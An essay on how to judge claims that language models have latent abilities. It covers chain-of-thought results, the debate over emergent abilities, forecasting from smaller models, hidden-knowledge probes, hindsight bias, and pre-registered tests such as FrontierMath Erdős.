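1. Only a display of an ability proves that a system has it.
2. Once a system has displayed an ability, the ability is no longer latent.
3. Therefore, nobody can establish that an ability is latent while it is still latent.

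If the argument is right, people can judge claims of latent ability only in hindsight, and anyone who makes one beforehand is guessing.

### What a later success settles

An ability is by definition no longer latent once a model displays it, but the display can show that the ability was latent earlier. Suppose testers fail to get a model to do a task on Monday, then find a prompt that works on Tuesday. If the weights are the same, the testers have learned that the ability was latent on Monday, and anyone who said then that the model had it was right.

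This reasoning requires the weights to be the same on both days. Anyone can check that for a model they have downloaded, but outsiders usually can't for a model that a company runs on its own servers. The success must also be more than luck, and the prompt must not have contained the answer. Even then, Tuesday's success shows only what that model could do. Next year's model may fail with the same prompt, or may easily do something that no prompt can get a model to do today.

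The claim that only a display proves an ability is false if "proves" means "gives good reason to believe". Le Verrier had good reason to believe in Neptune before Galle saw it, and the owner of a new wine glass has good reason to think it fragile because similar glasses have broken. If "proves" means "leaves no room for doubt", even a display may not be enough, since a model can succeed by luck or from memory.

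Testers can establish that a model has some latent abilities before it shows them. Suppose a laboratory has a list of 1,000 tasks that its model failed with ordinary prompts. It picks 100 of them at random and gives them to skilled prompt writers, who get the model to do 40. Because the sample was random, the laboratory can be fairly confident that the same effort would succeed on about 270 to 450 of the other 900 tasks (30% to 50%). This is good evidence that the model has many abilities it has not yet shown, although the laboratory doesn't know which tasks they cover.

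Evidence from similar systems is less reliable for models than for glasses. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compares small language models from the Pythia family that started training from different random weights. By the end of training, all ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million succeeded on a repetition task. At smaller sizes, only some models learned the task, so one model's success would have been weak evidence that another of the same size could learn it.

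### Step-by-step prompting in 2022

In 2022, a team led by Jason Wei at Google found that large models solved more mathematics problems when the prompt included examples solved step by step, a technique known as chain-of-thought prompting. It raised the score of Google's 540-billion-parameter model PaLM from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems.

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) put "Let's think step by step" at the start of a model's answer and let the model continue. They then added a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" to get the final answer. With OpenAI's text-davinci-002, this one sentence of prompting raised accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems with several steps, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K.

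The sentence contains no information about the problems, so it can't have taught the model how to solve them. Kojima and colleagues also tried 15 other phrases on MultiArith. Accuracy reached 77.3% with "First," but only 15.5% with "Abrakadabra!" and 18.8% with "Don't think. Just feel.", so adding any text at all was not enough. On a test of common sense, where there is less to calculate, the sentence lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%. A likely explanation is that a model does a limited amount of calculation for each token, so writing out the steps gives it more calculation and a record of its intermediate results.

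OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 further, so its scores are only weak evidence of what GPT-3 could do in 2020. But Kojima and colleagues also tested the original GPT-3 in four sizes.

| Prompt (accuracy on MultiArith) | 0.3 billion parameters | 1.3 billion | 6.7 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 2.0% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 3.3% |
| Eight examples, answers only | 5.2% | 5.2% | 4.0% | 8.1% |
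| "Let's think step by step" | 1.7% | 2.2% | 2.3% | 19.0% |
| Eight examples with steps | 4.3% | 1.8% | 6.3% | 44.3% |

If OpenAI had not changed the weights since 2020, the largest GPT-3 had been able to solve 44% of these problems for nearly two years, even though it solved 8% or less when prompted without steps. With those prompts, the model with 175 billion parameters did hardly better than one with 0.3 billion, but it did far better when the prompt got it to write out the steps. The flat scores were therefore poor evidence that larger models were no better at arithmetic.

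In 2021, Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell had already shown that the prompt "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps" helped with a simple arithmetic problem, but they did not measure its effect on a range of problems. Kojima and colleagues later did, and the prompt reached 72.2% accuracy on MultiArith. A reader of the earlier work could reasonably have expected an improvement in 2021, but one example was not enough to predict its size. Developers have since trained models to write out their reasoning without being asked.

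### Do abilities appear suddenly in larger models?

With step-by-step prompts, GPT-3's scores stay low for the three smaller sizes and then jump. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of similar results in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and concluded that nobody could predict such an ability simply by extrapolating from smaller models' scores. For example, with ordinary prompts, GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of short sums until it reached 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA, a Google model, did so until it reached 68 billion.

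Another of their examples is Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one worked example, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. PaLM later succeeded at 540 billion parameters without the major architectural changes that GPT-3's developers had proposed.

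A latent ability, which a model has but fails to show, is easy to confuse with an emergent one, which smaller models lack. Researchers usually base the claim that smaller models can't do a task on a few prompts. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) reports an argument that many apparently new abilities come from a predictable improvement in using the examples in a prompt, combined with training to follow instructions. If so, some smaller models may have the abilities but respond less well to the prompts that testers use.

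In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the jumps come instead from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has ten digits, a model gets each digit right independently with probability p, and only a completely correct answer counts. The chance of a correct answer is then p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each digit right (invented) | Chance of getting all ten right |
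|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

As models get larger, their chance of getting each digit right rises steadily, but their score for complete answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. Quanta Magazine reports that Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in addition problems, where larger models got more of the digits right.

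Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. On six tasks where scores jumped suddenly, they found that the probability models gave to the right answers rose steadily with model size, even among smaller models that scored near chance. But they pointed out that some jumps occur on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer to be completely correct. They also couldn't use the steady improvement to predict the model size at which scores would rise.

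Some jumps remain under smoother measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examines two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, using the probability models gave to the correct option instead of counting correct answers. Performance still began to improve only past a certain point. This can happen because a model that can't tell four options apart will keep giving the right one a probability of about 25%, however much it improves in other ways.

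*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a model can solve at a given difficulty only if it has enough layers, the successive stages in which it processes text. This is a good counterexample to the view that every jump in performance comes from how the task is scored, though the jumps on addition problems or exam questions may have a different cause.

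The dispute has since narrowed but is not settled. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, but some of these, such as word length, do not measure skill at a task. The Pythia experiments suggest that chance also matters, since the same ability appeared at different points in training depending on the random starting weights. Developers can rarely afford to train a very large model several times, so a jump in ability between two model sizes may be partly due to luck. *Agentic Large Language Models*, from October 2026, still presents the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

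Partial success that rises steadily can warn of full success. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes PassUntil, a method that measures very small success rates well enough to predict a model's chance of solving a problem from the results of smaller models. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts will usually score zero in a test of 100, but sampling until it succeeds can distinguish that rate from one in a million. Even a rare success shows the ability, so this method detects faint abilities rather than ones that have never shown.

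Forecasts of task scores remain less reliable than forecasts of how well a model will predict text. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), training after pretraining complicates forecasts of task scores because it often brings out latent abilities, so models that used similar amounts of computing can perform very differently.

### Forecasting from smaller models

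In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues tried to forecast when larger models would succeed at tasks on which available models still scored at about chance. They had noticed that fine-tuning on a task lets weaker models score above chance, and that with more training examples, even weaker models can do so. They therefore measured how capable a model had to be to beat chance as they reduced the number of examples, and extrapolated to a model that had seen only the few examples in an ordinary prompt.

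They measured a model's strength by its pretraining loss L, which is lower when the model predicts text better. They described its score on a task as

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B,

where B is roughly the score from guessing, E is the loss below which the score starts to rise, and A is how steeply it rises. The value of E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C.

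The forecast comes from fitting k, α and C to the fine-tuned models and then setting D to the number of examples in the prompt.

Snell and colleagues fitted the formulas to OpenLLaMA models with 3 billion parameters, saved at different stages of training, and checked the results against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks, the forecast was within 0.1 nats of the observed point (a nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms). They then left out the stronger of the small models to see how early a forecast could succeed.

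| Benchmark | Extra training compute between the forecast and success |
|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K, grade-school mathematics | 3.9 times |
| CoLA, judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

This tested the formula on results it had not used, but the larger models already existed, so the answers could have been known before the forecast was made. Snell and colleagues also compared several versions of the formula on the same four benchmarks, so their choice of the best one may partly reflect those benchmarks. On GSM8K, one forecast failed even though a forecast from weaker models had succeeded.

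The researchers made one real forecast. On APPS, a difficult set of programming problems, no LLaMA 2 model solved more than 0.16% on the first attempt. They predicted that a LLaMA 2 model would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of roughly 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this forecast with a larger model trained on different data. The gap in loss between the existing 70-billion-parameter model and the predicted one was only about 0.15 nats, so an error of 0.1 nats would mean a large error in the predicted size.

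The method forecasts an ability in a larger model but doesn't show that the smaller one has it. The fine-tuning often used a few hundred examples, which may have taught the small model the task. Snell and colleagues say they don't know whether fine-tuning brings out an ability that is already there or speeds up a change that more pretraining would cause anyway. The forecast can be useful either way.

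### A component that forms before the ability

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, a single-author preprint, Howe (2026) published forecasting rules before the results existed. The ability studied was copying from context. When "Zelda" reappears in a text that has already mentioned "Zelda Brown", a model with this ability predicts "Brown". Models usually do this with an attention head that depends on an earlier head, which passes on information about the preceding token. Howe asked whether the formation of the earlier head could be used to predict when copying would begin.

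He trained 30 small models on an artificial language, with the same settings but different random starting weights. The earlier head formed a median of 975 training steps before the model could copy, a warning of about 15% of the training. The models in which this head formed first were nearly always the first to copy. The training loss ranked the models equally well, but gave a median warning of only 50 steps.

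Howe then set a rule that copying would begin between 825 and 1,125 steps after the head formed. The forecast was right in all ten new runs with a wider model and in nine of ten with a different artificial language. The fixed interval failed when he changed how fast the models learned. He replaced it with a rule that the head forms about 84% of the way to the start of copying, and this rule was right in all five runs of a further test with new settings.

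The most important result may be that the rule failed when the earlier head was useful for something other than copying. Howe designed a language with this property and trained ten models in conditions that prevented copying. The head formed in all ten, so the rule gave ten false alarms. The head can support copying but is not enough for it on its own. Requiring a slight improvement in copying as well removed the false alarms, but that improvement is itself a faint display of the ability.

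Even a correct forecast here did not detect a latent ability, because the model could not yet copy when the head formed. Copying is also unusually easy to forecast because researchers already knew which components it needs. Nobody has a comparable list for most of the abilities that developers worry about.

### Answers that a model ranks first but never gives

In *Inside-Out* (2025), Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge in models that had finished training. They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on who wrote a book, who a person is married to, which label a musician records for and which company makes a product. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, and another language model marked them right or wrong. If the standard answer was not among the 1,000, they added it.

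They measured how well a model knew a fact by pairing each right answer with each wrong one:

knowledge = pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score / all pairs.

The result depends on whether the scores are external or internal. Gekhman and colleagues used three external scores: the probability that the model would give the answer, that probability adjusted for the answer's length, and the probability that the model would reply "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. For the internal score, they trained a probe on other questions. A probe is a simple classifier, and this one used the numbers inside the model to judge whether an answer was correct.

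One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same model name, B58. Google's model Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%, and it never answered "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples. The published example has two right answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

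| Source of the score | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 3 of 8 |
| Probability adjusted for length | 2 of 8 |
| Probability of "True" | 5 of 8 |
| Probe | 8 of 8 |

The probe did better than every external score for every model and question type. Its relative advantage over the best external score averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the standard answer above every wrong one even though the model had not given a right answer in 1,000 samples.

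Chance is unlikely to explain this if there were many different wrong answers. A random ranking of one right answer and 100 wrong ones would put the right one first only about 1% of the time. The probe also could not have succeeded just by favouring the answers the model was most likely to give, because the model was extremely unlikely to give these right answers.

It is less clear that the models had the ability to answer these questions. The probe ranked answers the researchers supplied, and a person may recognise a name on a list without being able to recall it. Information can also be present in something that can't use it. A tree's rings contain information about past droughts, but the tree can't answer questions about them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) likewise says researchers should consider carefully what they can conclude from the presence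 of information in a network.

When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among the models' own samples, average accuracy rose slightly, from 21.2% when the models always picked their most probable next token to 23.7%. Accuracy reached 32.0% when the researchers added the standard answer wherever the samples lacked it. The comparison with external scores is also provisional, because the researchers tried only three such scores. A better way of asking the model to check an answer might close the gap.

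Changing a model's internal state gives stronger evidence than reading it, because the model then has to produce the answer itself. In their steering experiment, Balasubramanian and colleagues got a model to show the ability without changing its weights, though under unusual conditions. But that team, like Le and colleagues, worked from the internal states of a model that already showed the skill, so neither experiment clearly found a skill before prompts could show it.

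Researchers could turn the hidden-knowledge result into a real forecast. They could take questions that a model has answered wrongly 1,000 times and separate those where the probe ranks the right answer first from the rest. They would keep this split secret while other people tried new prompts that did not contain the answers. If the new prompts produced many more right answers in the first group, the probe would have detected latent abilities before they showed. If the prompts did equally badly in both groups, the probe would have found, at most, information that the model did not use under any of those prompts.

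## What evidence is worth when it is interpreted in hindsight

People often conclude that a model had an ability all along only after it has surprised them. They may be right, because a later success can show that the ability was already there. But knowing the result makes the earlier evidence harder to judge. People misremember what they expected, adjust their theories to fit the result, and hear about successes but not failures. These problems need different remedies. A dated forecast, for example, guards against bad memory but does not reveal unpublished failures.

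### Remembering what one expected

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students a short account of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and listed four possible outcomes. One group rated how likely each outcome was. Four other groups, of about 20 students each, read the same account with a final sentence stating which outcome had occurred. Each of these groups read a different outcome, so at most one of the stated outcomes was true.

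| Outcome | Average rating without an ending | Average rating by those who read that this happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

A higher rating can be reasonable, because someone who knows little about a war can treat its result as evidence of which side was stronger. But in a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the ending, and their ratings still leaned toward it. This tendency is called hindsight bias.

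Hindsight also affects memory. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Mao. Later, when the students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had.

The effect has been replicated. In 2004 Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues combined 95 studies and found a moderate average shift of about 0.4 standard deviations. In 2021 a team led by Jieying Chen repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found the bias again. The team also found that people who learned the replication had succeeded thought its success had been more likely all along.

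Paul Slovic and Baruch Fischhoff found that hindsight bias shrinks when people explain how the outcome could have been different. The surest protection is a record of what people expected, made before they knew the result. Many people now find it obvious that a language model does better at arithmetic when it writes out the steps, but only what they wrote before 2022 can show whether they expected it.

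### Mercury and the two laws of gravity

Even with perfect memory, people would still have to judge how far a known fact supports a theory proposed later. Popper wanted theories to make risky predictions, and Lakatos at first counted only facts that nobody knew when the theory appeared. Mercury's orbit is an awkward case for Lakatos's rule. The orbit's closest point to the Sun moves about 43 arcseconds per century further than Newton's theory implies (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Astronomers had known of a discrepancy since 1859, so on a strict reading of the rule it could not support the theory of gravity that Einstein published in 1915.

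An earlier attempt to explain the same fact shows what the rule was meant to exclude. In Newton's law, gravity weakens with the square of the distance. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall suggested that the exponent might be 2 + δ, where δ is tiny. Mercury's orbit would then turn by about πδ radians each time the planet went round the Sun. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, so Hall could get the 43 arcseconds by setting δ to 0.00000016.

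In Einstein's theory the orbit turns each time by

6πGM / (a(1 − e²)c²) radians,

where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, a the orbit's average radius, e a measure of how stretched the orbit is, and c the speed of light. Astronomers had measured all of these for other reasons. The formula gives 0.0000005 radians per orbit, or 43 arcseconds per century, and contains nothing that Einstein could have adjusted.

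The philosopher John Worrall holds that a fact can support a theory, whenever the fact became known, as long as the theorist didn't use it to build the theory. By this standard Mercury's orbit supports Einstein's theory but not Hall's exponent, since Hall would have chosen a different exponent if the discrepancy had been different. Hall's law could still have gained support from other facts, but it implied that the Moon's orbit should turn by the same extra amount each time round, and Ernest Brown's calculations of that orbit ruled this out in 1903.

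It can be hard to say whether a theorist "used" a fact. In 1913 Einstein and Michele Besso calculated that an early version of Einstein's theory gave only 18 arcseconds for Mercury, and Einstein later listed this among his reasons for abandoning it. He used Mercury to help reject a draft, but not to set any number in the final theory. That seems a much milder use than Hall's. But the match would have been much less impressive if he had rejected a hundred drafts until one happened to give 43.

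Others think it doesn't matter whether a fact was known before a hypothesis or used to construct it. John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that the support a fact gives a hypothesis depends on what the fact and the hypothesis are, not on which came first. Probability theory seems to support this view. As with a failed test, how far a fact shifts the odds depends on how probable it is if the hypothesis is true and how probable it is if the hypothesis is false, not on when it was found. The historian Stephen Brush found that physicists in the 1920s gave the already known anomaly in Mercury's orbit at least as much weight as evidence for general relativity as the bending of starlight, which Einstein had predicted before astronomers measured it in 1919.

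Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober (2004) reconcile much of this by looking at overfitting, which means fitting a theory so closely to the data that it also fits chance patterns in them. Suppose someone tries 20 prompts on the same 50 questions, and with each prompt the model has an even chance of getting any question right. If the results for different prompts are independent, the best prompt will typically score about 63%. The extra 13 points come from choosing the prompt after seeing the scores, so the prompt will fall back to about 50% on new questions.

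Statisticians can correct for this when they know how much freedom the theorist had. One method, devised by Hirotugu Akaike, estimates how well a fitted theory will do on new data as

fit to the old data (log-likelihood) − number of adjustable parameters.

Hitchcock and Sober argue that if we know both quantities, it makes no further difference whether the data came before or after the theory. But often we don't know how many versions the theorist tried. In that case, a successful prediction is evidence that they did not overfit, because an overfitted theory would probably have failed.

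This explanation seems the best of the four, and hindsight bias adds a practical reason to prefer predictions. To weigh a known fact, one has to estimate how probable it would have been if the theory were false. The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980, using Mercury as an example, that a known fact already has a probability of 1, so one has to make the estimate by imagining not knowing it. Fischhoff asked people to do this in his second experiment, and they did it badly. The estimate is easier to make for Mercury, where anyone can repeat the calculation that shows the match, than for a theory stated only in words.

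### An ability announced after the fact

A claim that a model had a hidden ability is often more like Hall's exponent than Einstein's formula. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* describes a typical surprise. In about 80 minutes, the model apparently solved problem 1196 in a collection of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Formal checking was still under way. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, wrote that the work revealed a previously undescribed link between the structure of whole numbers and the theory of random processes. The Decoder concluded that new knowledge can lie hidden in what a model has already learned.

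If the proof is correct, it shows that the model could solve problem 1196. It is much weaker evidence that the model had a general ability to find connections mathematicians had missed. Someone who forms that claim because of this result needs other problems to test it. They would also have to specify roughly which problems the model should now solve and with what resources. Otherwise, they can count any later success as another example of the ability and dismiss any failure as a different kind of problem.

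Another explanation is that many people tried many problems. As with repeated sampling, enough attempts make at least one success likely, even if each attempt will probably fail. The success is real, but it is weak evidence of how often the model succeeds. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports that a database of AI attempts, compiled by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven, put the success rate at only 1 to 2%, with most successes on easier problems. That was in early 2026, and later models do better, but the public still hears mainly about the successes.

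### Yudkowsky's case for theories without forecasts

In September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about whether a theory needs a record of successful predictions before anyone relies on it. Richard Ngo worked at OpenAI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky is a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who expects advanced AI to be catastrophic. Their subject was expected utility, the idea that an agent weighs each possible outcome by how much it wants it and how likely it is:

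value of an action = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome × how much the agent wants it).

Yudkowsky used this idea to reason about AI systems that did not yet exist. Ngo asked which successful predictions it had produced, since a theory used to make strong claims about things nobody can check yet should also help explain things people can check.

Yudkowsky replied that a deep theory may make few new predictions because people already know many of its consequences from common sense. Evolutionary psychology, for example, predicts that people enjoy sex. This prediction doesn't impress anyone because everyone already knew it, but organisms might have evolved to want to roll down hills instead, and the theory explains why they didn't. He also thought it wrong to say that any theory can "predict" the past, because someone can make a theory fit anything only by deriving its consequences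 incorrectly.

Yudkowsky added that anyone reasoning about general intelligence has only two major cases to learn from, natural selection and human beings, and both are already familiar. A person who refuses to use theories supported by known facts will still make predictions, but will base them on unstated theories. He acknowledged that the lack of forecasts matters, and compared himself to someone lost in a forest without a map, who should work out which way is north and then walk with less confidence than a map would justify.

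Ngo accepted that known facts can support a theory. But he worried that people have often overestimated how well an elegant theory fits what they already know, and he thought advance predictions were almost the only reliable protection against this. The dispute was about whether Yudkowsky had derived his conclusions correctly. Ngo also noted that the theory of evolution has produced many new predictions besides the obvious ones, and he expected the same of any theory as deep as Yudkowsky believed expected utility to be.

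Yudkowsky is right that a theory can deserve belief even if it has made no advance predictions. Mercury's orbit would have been good evidence for Einstein's theory even if nobody had measured the bending of starlight. But expected utility theory is much more flexible than Einstein's formula. Ngo gave the example of an agent that turns down money for the sake of honour, and the theory can accommodate this by giving honour a high value. "People want some things more than others" is also true on nearly every theory of human behaviour, so it hardly favours this one. Hitchcock and Sober would ask for a prediction in these conditions.

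The same conversation shows how people can reinterpret an old argument once they know what happened. In 2008 Yudkowsky had argued that AI might advance quickly by improving itself. AI then did advance quickly, but because companies trained larger systems on more computers. He described this as a sound argument about the wrong subject. Ngo answered that the argument depended on an unstated assumption, that nothing else would make it less relevant, and that this assumption was false. Yudkowsky agreed and said the lesson was to state such assumptions openly. Doing so in 2008 would have left less to interpret in hindsight.

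In another conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed who deserved credit for GPT-3. Yudkowsky counted it as some evidence for the views of Dario Amodei, who had made something like an advance prediction of it. When asked what he had predicted between 2008 and 2015 about the abilities AI would have before it reached general intelligence, Yudkowsky couldn't recall any particular predictions. He said his theory did not tell him much about that period. Ngo remembered that Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, had been optimistic about language models while at OpenAI in the summer of 2018. Ngo did not know how far OpenAI's work on GPT-2 had got by then, so it is unclear whether Christiano's optimism was a forecast or a reaction to early results.

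### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Christiano wanted to settle such arguments with bets, and later in 2021 he offered to bet with Yudkowsky on any topic in AI, science or technology. He also complained about track records that people imagine in hindsight. Yudkowsky answered that it was not enough for Christiano to say that GPT-3 hadn't surprised him, because he needed to have said so beforehand. He added that once a graph is complete, somebody can always find a way to draw it as a straight line.

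Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually found a disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would be able to win a gold medal by the end of 2025. Christiano first said 4%, then raised this to 8% after looking through past contests. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in mid-2025, according to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026).

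The result is only weak evidence that Yudkowsky is a better forecaster than Christiano. Yudkowsky had given it twice the probability that Christiano had, so it doubles the odds in his favour. If no system had reached gold, the odds would have moved towards Christiano by a factor of only 92/84, or about 1.1. Christiano calculated that if he gave 4% to each of eight unlikely events, Yudkowsky gave each 12%, and none of them happened, the odds would double in his own favour. Establishing a reputation as a forecaster therefore takes many bets.

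Christiano also gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem in any contest from 2022 to 2025. The hardest problem is usually the sixth, but he stated a rule for when to use the third instead, including when the third was combinatorics and the sixth was algebra. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved the sixth problem, which only five of the human contestants fully solved. The sixth problem that year was algebra and the third was combinatorics, so under Christiano's rule the result did not count. Without the rule, the two sides could have kept arguing about whether it did.

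Yudkowsky said that he and Christiano found so few bets because they both expected the near future to continue existing trends, and disagreed mainly about what would happen once AI became much more powerful. If two theories agree about the next five years, no five-year forecast can distinguish them. Christiano accepted that this was possible, but said that in that case Yudkowsky should not later claim that events had gone the way he said. This seems fair, because events that both theories predicted cannot support one over the other.

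### Are reports of machine discovery refutable?

Mossel (2026), in *The Refutability Gap*, argues that claims about reasoning and discovery by language models fail Popper's test as researchers now report them. He gives four reasons:

- Nobody outside the company can search the training data, so nobody can tell whether a discovery was already in it.
- Companies keep updating their models, so even the original team may be unable to repeat an experiment.
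- Reports usually leave out the full exchange between the researchers and the model, which may have included decisive hints.
- Researchers seldom report failed attempts, or what the same people could have achieved without AI.

Mossel would require researchers to publish the training algorithm, the training data with a tool for searching it, the model, and every prompt and reply. If they claim AI made them more efficient, he also wants them to list who worked on the project, how much effort those people put in and what resources they used.

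His complaints about reporting are largely justified, but "not refutable" is too strong. Anyone who finds the result in an old journal can refute the claim that a model discovered something new. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* recalls that OpenAI researchers had earlier announced that a model had "found" the solution to an Erdős problem, when it had only found a published solution. Critics could show this from the published literature without access to the training data.

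Outsiders have no way to confirm that a result is new. If they search the literature and find nothing, the result may still be in a source they missed, perhaps in other words or another language. Making training data public, as Mossel requires, would help, but he concedes that such passages would be hard to find even then.

Different claims need different evidence. "A model produced this proof without help" needs the full exchange with the model. "The model can produce such proofs reliably" needs repeated trials, with the failures included. "AI makes mathematicians more productive" needs a comparison with mathematicians who work without it. "This proof is correct" needs only the proof, so it is equally testable whether the model is open or closed.

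Mossel treats a discovery that nobody can reproduce as a failure of method. But models sample their answers at random, so a second run may fail even if the first success was genuine. A claim that the model succeeds half the time can be tested over many runs, though no single run can refute it.

### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

A test published in September 2026 met many of these objections without using the training data or the model's weights. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, quote Tao's complaint about AI mathematics that "Successes are announced and failures are not." They fixed a list of 68 conjectures, all unproven in August 2026, and reported the result for every one. Tom Adamczewski works at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website cataloguing more than 1,200 Erdős problems, picked the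 68 from the 652 that were still open.

Each model made one attempt at each problem, without human help or internet access, and stopped after spending $300 or working for 72 hours. To solve a problem, a model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

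Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with Astra, varying the harness and allowing larger budgets. Astra solved five problems at least once across all its attempts.

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success | Counts towards the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | yes |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | yes |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | no |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | no |
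| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | no |

If they had announced only the five successes, readers could not have known whether Astra solved nearly every problem it tried or almost none. But they also reported 172 completed attempts on 56 of the other 63 problems, between two and five on each, and none succeeded. All attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. The scored run cost about $20,000, or about $10,000 for each problem it solved.

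The failures also make the successes more informative. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten of its attempts, each time for less than $300, while the other four models failed in all eight of theirs. These results are much better evidence of a real difference than the headline scores. Even if Astra and one other model had equal chances on every problem, Astra would get both of two successes a quarter of the time.

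Problem 1 shows why a budget needs to be fixed beforehand. Erdős posed it in 1931 and called it perhaps his first serious problem. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. The question is whether the largest number in a set of n members must grow at least in proportion to 2ⁿ. Astra found in the scored run that it need not, but the result does not count.

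OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices when the test began, so the testers used Sol's. Astra's prices turned out to be about twice as high, and attempts that should have stopped at $300 had cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated every cost afterwards and removed the disproof of problem 1, which had cost $405. They made this change after seeing the results, but the $300 limit was already fixed, so they had little freedom to choose a convenient answer. The correction is still imperfect because the running total shown to Astra during the test used the wrong prices. Astra might have worked differently if the total had shown how little money was left.

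Three of the five solutions therefore came from an ability that the scored run did not count or did not bring out. The score is still a valid measure of what Astra does with one attempt and $300, which is different from what it does with further attempts.

Bloom's list also preserves a judgement that would be hard to recover later, because a problem tends to look easier once somebody has solved it. According to The Decoder, Tao warned that some problems had stayed open for 50 years mainly because nobody had seriously tried them. Bloom chose problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had written it, and he said so before anyone had solved them. He also predicted that an AI solution would very probably contain important new ideas. Mathematicians can now check this prediction against the five proofs, though they had not yet studied them closely when the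 results came out.

By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by someone, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. These proofs show that methods the test had not tried could solve some of the 68. But they came from outside the test, and their number does not measure what one $300 attempt would achieve, so they are not enough to conclude in hindsight that the score of 2 badly underrated AI.

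### What registration repairs

Registering a test means publishing the tasks, the budget and the rules for success before running it, and reporting every result afterwards. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large heart-disease trials funded by the US government from before and after 2000, when registration became usual. Of the trials published before 2000, 17 of 30 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 afterwards. Researchers who have to name their main outcome in advance can't pick whichever one looks best, but other things also changed over those years, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

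Fixing the tasks in advance prevents testers from choosing problems that suit the model, and fixing the budget prevents them from continuing until something works. Reporting failures lets readers calculate how often the model succeeded. If people also record how well they expect the model to do, nobody has to rely on memory for what was expected. Of these steps, reporting failures probably matters most for claims about latent abilities, because those claims so often begin with a single striking success.

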